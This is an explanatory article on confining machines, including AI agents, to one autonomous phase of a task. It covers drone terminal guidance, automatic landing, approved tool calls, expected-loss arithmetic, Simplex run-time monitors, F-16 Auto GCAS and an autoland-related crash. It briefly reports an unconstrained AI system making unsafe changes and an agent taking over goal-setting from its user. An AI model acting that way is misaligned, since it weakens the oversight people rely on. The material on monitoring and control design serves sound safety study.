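# Limiting AI autonomy to one phase of a task as a safety measure

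## What does it mean to give a machine control of only one phase of a task?

Some machines act without human input for only part of a task. People choose the goal, prepare the work and start the machine. The machine then acts alone for a limited period, called the *autonomous phase*, and in most designs people take over again when it ends. Aircraft and missile engineers have built systems this way for decades. Developers of AI programs that can act on a computer now do the same, often as a safety measure.

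In *terminal guidance*, a pilot flies a small attack drone by video link, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the marked image and steers the drone for its last seconds of flight, even if jamming cuts the link. United States policy uses the term "semi-autonomous" for weapons meant to engage only targets that an operator selected. In an *automatic landing*, the crew choose the runway, configure the aircraft and arm the system, and the autopilot follows radio signals down to the ground and along the centreline until the crew take over. In a *single tool call*, a programmer asks an AI system why a test is failing, the system proposes one command, the programmer approves it, the command runs, and the system stops once it has the result.

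The autonomous phase lasts seconds for the drone, minutes for the aircraft and perhaps a fraction of a second for the command. Its length is a poor guide to how much harm the machine can do, since one command can erase a disk.

All three cases rest on a division between goal-setting and execution. *Goal-setting* means deciding what to achieve, by which broad approach, and what will count as done. *Execution* means choosing and carrying out the steps that serve a goal already set. The line between them is not sharp, because a large goal breaks down into smaller ones that someone or something has to set along the way. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has the same mission on a highway and in a city centre but different specific goals. It also separates transient goals, which the system can set aside once it reaches them (a destination),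 from invariant goals, which must hold throughout (never hit anything). Someone who starts an autonomous phase usually states only the transient goal and leaves the invariant ones to the designer, who may not have thought of them all.

In AI, *agent* now commonly means a system that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the loop into gathering context, taking an action, and observing the outcome. The *harness* is the software around the language model that runs this loop and executes the actions. A *tool call* is one of these actions, such as reading a file or running a command.

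Phase limits are harder to reason about for agents than for autopilots. An autopilot landing a plane follows control laws that engineers wrote and tested in advance. An ordinary process likewise executes a program, whereas an agent generates and revises its course of action as it goes. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses this contrast to define agents. Someone who lets an agent work alone for ten minutes therefore cannot read its steps beforehand. Approving a single tool call seems to avoid this problem, because the person can see the command the agent wrote before it runs.

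### The parts of an autonomous phase

Every autonomous phase has five parts. A designer who leaves one of them unspecified still gets some version of it by default.

People fix the target, the runway or the command beforehand, along with any permissions the machine will have. The *opening condition* is the event or command that starts the phase, and it need not be a human decision. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* uses the term "invocation authority" for the power to switch automation on, which may lie with the person, the computer, or both through mutual suggestions and approvals. Cars already use several kinds of trigger. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) lists the press of a button, an emergency (automatic braking can start by itself and override the driver), the stage or location of the trip,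 and physiological signals from the driver. An unmanned aircraft that flies home when it loses its radio link starts that phase without anyone ordering it at the time.

The *operating envelope* is the set of conditions and permitted actions for which designers built and tested the phase. The machine may still run outside it, but the tests give no reason to expect it to run well there.

The *closing condition* is the event, time limit or command that ends the phase. An experimental manipulator arm at MIT in the late 1970s had two closing conditions for the task of removing a nut from a bolt. The operator recorded the position of the nut and started the program. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the resisting force exceeded a set value, the nut was still on the bolt, and the arm went back and turned it again. If the force stayed below that value, the program treated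 the nut as free and returned control to the operator. The operator could also end the phase at any moment by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button. Low resistance was only a proxy for the nut being free, because the gripper could have slipped off the nut and met little resistance too. The program would then have ended with the nut still on the bolt.

The last question is who resumes control. A *handover* is a transfer of control between person and machine, in either direction, and the person may be slow to accept it. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) treats handover as the central design problem for systems that can work alone under some conditions but may need human help to reach their goals. Such a system is in a "live state" while it can still reach the goal with human help, and at a "dead end" once it cannot. When the Mars rover Curiosity detects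 certain irregularities, it enters a safe mode and waits for engineers on Earth to assess the situation and make a new plan. Zilberstein calls a system "strong" only if it includes possible human actions in its planning and always stays in a safe state, given a realistic model of how late and how wrong people can be. The tool call is the easy case by that standard, since an agent usually does no harm by waiting for approval. Handover is harder for an aircraft just above the runway, which cannot wait, and impossible for a drone that has already hit its target.

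| Part | Terminal guidance | Automatic landing | Single tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people fix beforehand | The target and the decision to attack | Airport, runway, approach, aircraft configuration | The task, the agent's permissions, the exact command |
| Opening condition | Operator marks the target and commits the drone | Crew arm the system and the autopilot picks up the landing signals | Person approves the command |
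| Operating envelope | Range, visibility, a target distinct from its background | Wind limits, working equipment on the ground and on board | The files, network and rights open to the command |
| Closing condition | Impact, loss of the target, or an abort | End of the landing roll, or the crew disconnect the autopilot | The command finishes, fails or runs out of time |
| Who resumes control | Nobody after impact; the operator after an abort, if the link survives | The crew | The agent, which proposes its next step to the person |

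### Levels of automation

Most writing on the subject divides control by level rather than by phase. This approach goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their manipulators. It describes a scale of ten levels. At level 1, the human does the whole job until handing it to the computer to implement. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human stops it in time. At level 10, the computer decides whether to do the job, does it if so, and decides whether to tell anyone.

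An approved tool call fits the fifth level of the scale well, but no single level fits the drone's whole flight. The drone is near the bottom of the scale for most of the flight, while a person steers it and looks for targets, and close to the top in the last seconds. An average of the two levels would be inaccurate for every part of the flight.

The 1978 report also distinguishes between sharing and trading control, which suits phases better. A person and a computer *share* control when they work on the same task at the same time, and *trade* it when they work on the task at different times. An autonomous phase is a period of traded control, which can cover only part of the work. As de Winter and colleagues point out, a driver using adaptive cruise control has traded away control of the car's speed but still takes part in steering. A description of a phase therefore has to include what the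 machine controls as well as when.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a system's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each function can have its own level of automation, instead of one level for the whole system. A radar might collect and sort data with no human help while the crew makes every decision.

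*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a flight experiment that tested one such split. In the partly automated condition, the computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in that condition than under full automation, and the paper uses its results to support leaving release with the pilot on performance grounds alone. Terminal guidance reverses these roles, with the person identifying the target and the machine carrying out the final action. The experiment is therefore evidence that some human involvement can help, but not evidence about whether the drone's arrangement is a good one.

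The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report to the US Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, reviewed many military studies of "levels of autonomy" and recommended that the Department of Defense stop using such levels. The Board argued that they wrongly imply a vehicle can operate at one level for an entire mission. In practice, some functions need a human while the computer handles others, so a system can be at several levels at once. The Board proposed that designers state explicitly which functions go to the person and which to the computer, and that they allow the answer to vary by mission phase. It wanted more autonomy, because it thought the military was underusing proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing. People can therefore use a division into phases to extend a machine's role as easily as to restrict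 it.

The level of automation describes how much the machine does, while the phase describes when it has control and over what. The drone has a very high level of automation, but only over steering and only for a few seconds, so knowing just the level or just the phase would mislead a reader.

### Five roles for the user of an agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the clearest current version of the levels for AI agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and it sorts agents by the role left to the user. To show that the level is a design choice rather than a product of ability, the paper keeps the model, the tools and the request the same at every level. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

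As an *operator*, the user plans the research and does most of it, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request. A *collaborator* divides the work with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time. A *consultant* gives preferences and direction when asked, while the agent plans and executes the task; the consultant can pause the agent and request changes but may have no way to take over the work. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential step. An *observer* can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

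Before writing a final report, an agent may ask a user in the consultant role what they want from it. With a user in the approver role, the agent has already chosen a casual, bullet-pointed format and asks them to approve it. The agent has then taken over part of the goal-setting, deciding what the report should look like, and the user can only object to its choice. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems at the approver level.

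They also propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. The certificate would have to be renewed if the agent were given a new tool. Testers would determine an agent's level by running it alone on a set of tasks, then adding human involvement each round until it passed a threshold. This procedure would measure how much help an agent needs, but not how carefully people give that help in ordinary use.

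One person can move through several of these roles in a few minutes. The programmer with the failing test is an operator while thinking about the bug, an approver when the command appears, and an observer with an off-switch while it runs.

Other scales of AI autonomy number their levels differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium, includes one scale whose lowest level is a system that can conduct a single automated task, and another whose lowest level is a human in full control who uses AI for mundane sub-tasks. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), agents at the first level execute bounded tasks when a person invokes them, while agents at the second only recommend and people carry out everything, so the higher level permits less action. The first level is close to a phase limit. The framework describes its errors as confined to one invocation and corrected directly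 by the person who started it, which is true of a misspelt file name but not of a payment to the wrong account.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) comes closer to dividing control by phase, since it assigns autonomy levels to particular actions in building, defending and testing software. Five criteria guide the choice of level: how serious the consequences are, whether they are reversible, how quickly the action must happen, whether anyone can verify the result, and how exposed the action is to an adversary.

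### Other limits that accompany a phase limit

Designers who limit a machine to one phase usually also restrict which tools it can use, where it can act, how much it can spend and how long it can run. Feng and colleagues use an example to show that limiting an agent's tools is different from supervising it. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has little capacity to act but a great deal of autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask has more capacity and less autonomy.

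Together, these limits determine the *reachable set*, which is every state of the world the machine could bring about before the phase closes. A one-second phase with administrator rights over a company's servers can allow far worse states than an hour-long phase inside a sealed test computer. Time is hard to classify because a time limit may itself be the condition that closes the phase.

Evidence is hard to interpret when a study tests several kinds of limits together. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) compared a constrained AI system with an unconstrained one on 25 tasks. The constrained version completed 23. The unconstrained version completed 17 and made two unsafe changes, even though it had more actions available and no confirmation delays. This is evidence against the assumption that restrictions always reduce performance. But the unconstrained version also had fewer validation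 checks, so the comparison cannot show how much the confirmations contributed, and confirmation is the only one of these controls that resembles a phase limit.

Confining a machine to one phase of a task raises two questions: when does this reduce the risk of harm, and when does it leave people with only *nominal control*, which a person holds on paper but cannot or does not use to change the outcome? Ghanem argues that people must keep authority over the specification, accountability, and the power to halt, but a person can hold any of these in name alone. Handing over a phase can reduce risk even when people keep little real control. For example, an automatic landing may be safer than a manual one in fog, although the crew can do little in its last seconds. The risk can also stay high when people do have real control, as when a programmer carefully reads every command on a machine where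 a single mistake would destroy the only backup.

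## How can a short autonomous phase reduce risk?

Engineers often compare two ways of doing a task by their expected loss. They take each thing that could go wrong, multiply its probability by the harm it would do, and add up the results. When a person and a machine divide a task between them, the loss has four parts:

expected loss = goal loss + machine loss + human loss + handover loss

*Goal loss* comes from pursuing the wrong goal, such as accurately steering a drone into the wrong vehicle. *Machine loss* comes from errors in the autonomous phase that no person or system catches in time. *Human loss* comes from the errors people make in the rest of the task. *Handover loss* comes from mistakes when control passes between person and machine, such as when a pilot believes the autopilot is on but it is off.

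A phase limit reduces machine loss because the machine acts for less time and usually with fewer permissions. It has little effect on goal loss, although people who do more of the work have more chances to notice a wrong goal. Human loss rises because people do work the machine would otherwise have done, and handover loss usually rises because control passes between people and the machine more often. The limit therefore reduces risk only if machine loss falls by more than the other losses rise.

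### A worked example

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes and the machine has a 0.1% chance of making a serious error in any one minute. Its chance of finishing without an error is 0.999⁶⁰, or about 94.2%, so its chance of making one is about 5.8%. If an error does 100 units of harm, the expected loss under full autonomy is about 5.8 units.

Now suppose the designer limits the machine to 3 minutes and restricts its permissions so that an error can do only 2 units of harm. The probability of an error falls to about 0.3%, and the machine loss falls to about 0.006 units, nearly a thousand times smaller than before. The shorter time reduces the loss by a factor of about 19, and the smaller harm reduces it by a factor of 50.

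People still have to do the other 57 minutes of work. If they have a 0.3% chance of making an error each minute, the chance of at least one error is about 15.7%. The limit reduces total expected harm only if such an error causes less than about 37 units of harm.

| Arrangement | Machine loss | Human loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine works 60 minutes, an error costs 100 | 5.83 | 0 | 5.83 |
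| Machine works 3 minutes, a human error costs 10 | 0.006 | 1.57 | 1.58 |
| Machine works 3 minutes, a human error costs 37 | 0.006 | 5.82 | 5.83 |
| Machine works 3 minutes, a human error costs 100 | 0.006 | 15.74 | 15.75 |
| Machine works 60 minutes, an error costs 2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |

If a human error does the same 100 units of harm as an unrestricted machine error, the limit nearly triples the expected loss. To avoid increasing the loss, people would need an error rate of no more than about 0.105% per minute, which is almost exactly the machine's rate. A phase limit thus makes sense when people are about as reliable as the machine, or when their mistakes do less harm because they tend to notice and correct them.

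The last row of the table shows the best arrangement. If the designer can limit the harm to 2 units for the whole hour, there is little reason to involve people. This is usually impossible, because some part of the task needs the access that makes serious harm possible.

The table leaves out handovers. Two handovers, each with a 1% chance of causing 50 units of harm, would add 1 unit to the expected loss and lower the break-even harm from a human error from 37 units to about 31.

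The calculation also assumes that errors occur independently and at a constant rate, and that a second error adds no further harm. Real tasks often break these assumptions. People may give the machine the hardest minutes, such as a landing in fog, when its error rate will be higher than average. People's own error rate rises as they tire during a long task. Errors can also share a cause. Suppose that the machine's errors all come from outdated maps, which affect 5.8% of tasks and cause an error as soon as the machine takes control. Then a 3-minute phase fails as often as a 60-minute one, and the machine loss is 0.12 units instead of 0.006. Short phases also add up when repeated, so twenty 3-minute phases expose people to the machine for the full hour.

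### What the machine can reach

In the example, the cap on harm reduced risk more than the cap on time did. The cap on harm limits which states the AI can reach.

A time limit reduces the range of outcomes an AI system can reach when physics limits how fast the system can act. A drone with a top speed of 30 metres a second can travel at most 90 metres in three seconds. Software has no comparable speed limit, so halving the time allowed for a command that deletes a company's customer records would not reduce the loss. The size of the loss depends on whether the agent's account has permission to delete the records, whether the agent is working on a copy, and whether there is a backup on a system the agent cannot access.

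The state in which the machine leaves things also matters, because harm can become unavoidable before it happens. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the rule "do not hit the wall", but no driver could stop it in time. The paper distinguishes the *constraint set*, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the *safe set*, which contains only the states from which the system can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. For a car at distance *d* from the wall, with speed *v* and maximum braking *a*, the safe set contains every state in which *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. With good brakes, a car at 100 miles per hour needs about 125 metres to stop.

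If an autonomous phase ends inside the constraint set but outside the safe set, people regain control too late to prevent a disaster. This can also happen with software. An agent that overwrites the only copy of an encryption key leaves every file in place, and no one discovers the loss until someone tries to open a file weeks later. Designers estimating the worst harm a phase can do have to count these states as losses, even though nothing looks wrong when the phase ends.

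### When a phase limit really reduces risk

The goal has to be fixed before the autonomous phase begins. If a programmer tells an agent to tidy up a folder, the agent has to decide which files are clutter, so it sets part of the goal itself during the phase, when nobody is watching. If the programmer instead names three files to delete, the agent only has to delete them.

The set of states the AI can reach during the autonomous phase has to be small, and people have to be able to recover from nearly all of them. This condition does the most to reduce the harm from an error.

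Designers also need to test the autonomous phase in the conditions where people will use it, because an error rate of 0.1% a minute applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* examined NASA software that takes control of an aircraft to keep it from hitting the ground. In more than 60,000 simulated conditions, the software gave protection 98.5% of the time. The researchers then used over 3,000 hours of position data from more than 8,000 real flights to see when the software would have stepped in. In over 30% of those flights, it would have done so unnecessarily, especially near airports, where aircraft fly low on purpose. The simulations measured how well the software dealt with danger, so they didn't show how often it would interrupt an ordinary approach.

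The abort has to work even for a machine that cannot simply stop. Such a machine needs a safe state that it can reach from any point in the phase. Zilberstein suggests that a planning system should put this ahead of reaching the goal efficiently. He hypothesizes that a fairly small plan can cover everything the system needs to stay safe, even if it does not yet cover every way of finishing the job.

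Finally, a person or a machine has to be able to check the result before anyone relies on it. Machine loss includes only uncaught errors, so a check that catches nine in ten before they do harm cuts it to a tenth. Checking the result doesn't help if the harm is already done when the phase ends, as when a drone hits its target.

### Run-time assurance and the Simplex architecture

If a person has to notice trouble before an abort can start, the abort can be no faster than that person. *Run-time assurance* automates the abort. Software checks commands while the system is running and replaces any that would make it unsafe. A common design is the *Simplex architecture*, which has three main parts. An untrusted controller does the job well, but nobody can fully verify it. A trusted fallback does something simple and safe. A monitor selects which of the two controls the machine.

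Take a car 50 metres from a wall, travelling at 20 metres a second, with brakes that take 8 metres a second off its speed every second. It needs 25 metres to stop. Ten times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command, in this case to hold the current speed.
2. The monitor works out where that command would put the car, which is 2 metres closer to the wall.
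3. The monitor works out whether the fallback, full braking, could still stop the car from there.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If it could not, the fallback brakes at once.

The car follows the controller's commands until it is 26 metres from the wall. Another step at the same speed would leave 24 metres, which is too little to stop in, so the fallback takes over and stops the car one metre from the wall.

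The safety argument is an induction. The car starts in a state from which the fallback works, and the monitor accepts only commands that lead to another such state, so the fallback is always available. The argument does not depend on how the untrusted controller works, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers can make the controller more complex or replace it without repeating the safety proof.

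The argument depends on the monitor having an accurate model of the car. On a wet road the real stopping distance might be 40 metres, so the monitor would step in too late. Engineers add a buffer or have the monitor calculate a range of possible futures instead of one. Someone also has to verify the monitor and the switch, which is a reason to keep both simple.

The Boeing 777 uses a version of this scheme. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a complex controller flies the aircraft while a secondary one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps it within the limits of the earlier design. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to prove in advance that the fallback is safe by checking the fallback's proposals as the system runs. In one of the paper's case studies, a system using neural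 networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 fighter aircraft, even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands. The system keeps the last plan that passed the check and follows it if the fallback cannot find a new safe plan, a method Hobbs and colleagues also describe.

Machine learning has increased interest in the method. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that testing and verification before deployment cannot cover every situation a learned controller will meet in an open environment, and proposes Simplex for the rest.

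Simplex can bring a system close to the last row of the table, with a machine that works for the whole hour while a monitor keeps it away from serious harm. But someone has to write down which states are unsafe and predict how each command changes the state. Both are easy for a car and a wall but much harder for an agent that sends emails, because the harm in an email depends on its content and who reads it. Run-time assurance also adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for an attacker. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller would do the job or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively.

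### Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The untrusted controller in a Simplex design can be a human. For example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) monitors a fighter pilot and takes control for a few seconds if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Unlike the phase limit in the worked example, which kept an unreliable machine out of most of a task, Auto GCAS reduces deaths by bringing a reliable machine into a human task at the moment when a human error would be fatal.

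Auto GCAS is designed to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to US Air Force statistics on the *Auto GCAS* page of Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) cites a military study from 2005–06 which found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite numerous ground warning systems. Pilots switched off systems that gave too many false warnings. A disoriented pilot could misread a warning or fly the wrong manoeuvre, and an unconscious one could not respond.

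Auto GCAS locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, projects its path, and compares that path with the ground ahead. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. This is its only manoeuvre in the F-16, so the set of states the aircraft can reach under its control is small, and engineers can test the manoeuvre thoroughly in advance.

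The hardest design question was when the system should take control. An early pull-up would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose. In flight tests in the 1990s, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds, pulled up when they reached their comfort limit, and then rated how anxious they had felt. The engineers concluded from these results that the recovery should start no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground. Every error in the map, the navigation and the model of the aircraft has to fit within those 1.5 seconds, or about 300 metres of flight at 400 knots.

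The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying, or switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

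In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, understood the danger but could only radio him, and ordered him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took control and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

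Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. In December 2026, the head of its Israeli subsidiary said the system had saved at least that many when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. It also states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain, which is an estimate of its capability, not an observed fall in deaths.

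Every count of saves depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the system. EurAsian Times describes three events that the Air Force Safety Center counts as saves, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one of them, apparently because the available data and software versions differed. The evidence is strongest when the pilot was unconscious, though some doubt remains. Popular Science reported two such cases over a Nevada range, where the system activated at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. They might have woken anyway, though probably too late.

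There is less evidence on nuisance activations. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, quotes a former member of a US Air Force test squadron who recalled three in 1,000 hours of the squadron's flying, plus one pull-up during a strafing run that he attributed to rising terrain. This is one person's memory of one unit, but it suggests a far lower rate than the 30% of flights in the NASA study, where the software had to handle ordinary traffic near airports. An unneeded pull-up in a fighter usually wastes a few seconds and spoils a manoeuvre, although it could be dangerous close to another aircraft.

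Pilots and engineers both seem comfortable letting the machine act first. Niedober and colleagues asked 15 Auto GCAS engineers for the highest level of automation they would accept on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. Most (80%) chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. In a companion study, 65% of test pilots chose the same level. The US Navy plans to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

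Protection can also change how pilots fly. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that pilots generally trusted the system to an appropriate degree and kept a healthy scepticism about it, but that a display cue showing when it was about to activate could alter how they flew. If pilots used the cue to fly closer to the ground, having the protection would make human error more likely, and the system would prevent fewer crashes than its technical reliability implies.

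## Why does automatic landing work, and how has it failed?

Airlines use automatic landing mainly in fog and low cloud, when pilots cannot see enough of the runway to land by hand. The autopilot follows two radio beams down to the runway and then follows one of them along it, a task narrow enough to test thoroughly.

The beams come from an *instrument landing system* (ILS) on the ground. The *localizer*, a row of antennas beyond the far end of the runway, marks the centreline with two overlapping signals. One is stronger to the left of the centreline and the other to the right, so a receiver on the aircraft can compare them to work out how far the aircraft is off to one side. A second transmitter marks the *glide slope*, a descent path usually angled at 3 degrees.

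Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, described the Boeing 777's system in their report on a 2011 landing at Munich. An automatic landing in that aircraft goes roughly like this:

1. The crew choose the airport and runway, check that the weather and equipment allow an automatic landing, and set the flaps and approach speed.
2. The autopilot picks up the localizer and then the glide slope. It steers the aircraft down the beams while the *autothrottle*, which controls engine power, holds the selected speed.
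3. The crew check that the display reads LAND 3 or LAND 2. Without one of these the autopilot will not carry out the next step.
4. At about 50 feet the autopilot begins the *flare*, raising the nose to soften the touchdown. The autothrottle cuts the engines to idle between 50 and 25 feet.
5. After touchdown the autopilot uses the rudder and the nose wheel to follow the localizer along the runway, until the crew disconnect it.

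Until touchdown, the crew can abandon the landing and climb away, which pilots call a *go-around*. In poor visibility, the rules require a go-around at 1,000 feet unless the aircraft is on its path and at the right speed, and the crew have finished the landing checklist. The rules also require one at a lower height, called the *decision height*, unless the crew can see enough to judge that the landing will be safe.

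Some aircraft also have an *alert height*, usually between 100 and 300 feet. If a required backup fails above that height, the crew normally go around, but if it fails below, they ignore the failure and let the autopilot land. An aircraft flying at 140 knots down a 3-degree path descends about 12 feet a second, so at 100 feet it is about eight seconds from the ground. A second failure in those eight seconds is very unlikely, and a hurried go-around so close to the runway has its own dangers.

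### Who takes over after a fault

Ignoring a failure makes sense only if the remaining equipment can complete the landing. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* (2022), part of the European regulator's standard for landing in very low visibility, distinguishes two designs. When a *fail-passive* system develops a fault, it stops flying the landing without disturbing the aircraft's path, and the pilot takes over. A typical version compares the outputs of two autopilots and disconnects if they disagree, because the comparison cannot identify which is wrong. A *fail-operational* system can lose a part and still complete the landing. If it has three autopilots, for example, it can follow the two that agree and disregard the third.

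The pilot of a fail-passive aircraft is the backup and needs to see the runway to complete the landing if the automatic system fails. European rules therefore generally require a decision height of at least 50 feet for such aircraft. A fail-operational aircraft has its own backup, so it can land with a lower decision height or none.

The permitted failure rates differ accordingly. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) allows a fail-passive system to lose automatic control below the decision height up to once in 1,000 approaches, if manufacturers have shown that a pilot can land or go around safely from there without exceptional skill, alertness or strength. For a fail-operational system, total loss below the alert height must be "extremely remote", which in European certification means a probability of about one in ten million per flight hour or less.

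Regulators sort low-visibility landings into categories. The German guideline that the BFU quotes sets the limits below. *Runway visual range* is the distance at which a pilot on the centreline can see the runway's markings or lights.

| Category | Decision height | Minimum runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet or more | 550 m |
| II | 100 to 200 feet | 300 m |
| IIIa | 50 to 100 feet | 200 m |
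| IIIb | Below 50 feet, or none | 75 m |
| IIIc | None | None |

The US regulator, the FAA (2012), has since dropped the definitions of IIIa, IIIb and IIIc, but current rules still follow the same logic, requiring a system that depends less on the crew when the crew can see less. UK CAA's *AMC5 SPA.LVO.100 Low visibility operations* allows a landing with 75 metres of visibility only if the system that steers along the runway is fail-operational. With a fail-passive system, the minimum is 125 metres.

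### The certification targets

EASA's *Easy Access Rules for All-Weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022) requires automatic landing to be at least as safe as manual landing. The system must meet its safety targets on the landings it actually makes. Manufacturers can't average its failures over all landings, including manual ones, so a system used for only one landing in a hundred isn't allowed to fail a hundred times as often.

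The main targets limit where the aircraft touches down. It should land between 60 and 823 metres past the threshold, where the runway begins. On a runway 45 metres wide, its outer wheels should be within 21 metres of the centreline, which leaves 1.5 metres to the edge. The acceptable chance of landing outside each limit is one in a million, averaged over the expected range of conditions. If one variable, such as landing weight, is at its worst value, it is generally one in 100,000. The chance of a wing tip or engine hitting the ground before the wheels has to be ten times smaller in each case.

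Test flights alone cannot prove figures like these. Manufacturers typically make about 100 test landings, and even 100 perfect landings would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Demonstrating a rate of one in a million directly would take about three million landings without a miss. Manufacturers therefore simulate landings in many combinations of wind, weight, equipment error and beam quality, and use the real landings to check that the simulation is accurate. The estimated failure rate can still be wrong if the simulation doesn't vary something that affects real landings.

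EASA allows the landing system to cause go-arounds (abandoned landings) below 500 feet in up to 5% of approaches, which is 50,000 times the rate it accepts for landing outside one edge of the box. It can allow this many because going around is usually safe. Another rule says that in normal conditions the autopilot must not fly in an unusual way that would prompt a pilot to intervene, so unusual flying helps the crew notice when they need to go around.

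### Protecting the beam

The autopilot cannot detect the runway itself, so it depends on the localizer, a radio signal that marks the runway's centerline. For landings with no decision height, EASA calls for ground equipment with no more than a one in two billion chance of giving false guidance undetected, and no more than a one in 500,000 chance of losing the signal. But even when the transmitter works perfectly, a large metal object, such as a taxiing aircraft, can reflect or block its signal.

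Airports therefore protect zones around the antennas. In Germany, controllers apply low-visibility procedures when the runway visual range falls to 600 metres or the cloud base to 200 feet. Once an arriving aircraft is within two nautical miles of the runway, they have to keep other traffic from distorting the signal it receives. Category II and III operations also require a monitor near the approach end of the runway to detect distortion. This spacing reduces the number of flights an airport can handle, so controllers relax it when the weather clears.

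The FAA splits its approval the same way. *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* covers the aircraft, and *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018) covers the operation, with chapters on crew training, airports, navigation facilities and lighting. An airline that flew a certified aircraft with an untrained crew to an unprotected runway would not have automatic landing's safety record.

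### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The main official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The left one read −8 feet while the aircraft was near 2,000 feet, and the reading was marked valid. The autothrottle used the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left was flagged as faulty. Because the flaps were extended and the measured height was below 27 feet, the autothrottle entered flare mode and reduced the engines to idle.

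The autopilot in use took its height from the right altimeter, which was correct, so it kept following the glide slope while the other half of the automation was landing the aircraft. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot raised the nose to maintain lift. Turkish Airlines trained its crews to fly such approaches with both autopilots engaged, according to AeroSafety World (2010), but the second one would not engage. The flight was therefore on an automatic approach without the redundancy of a full automatic landing.

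The landing phase is supposed to start when a height reading below 27 feet indicates that the aircraft is over the runway, but one faulty sensor started it almost 2,000 feet too early. The autothrottle did not compare the faulty reading with the correct one, which was available on board throughout.

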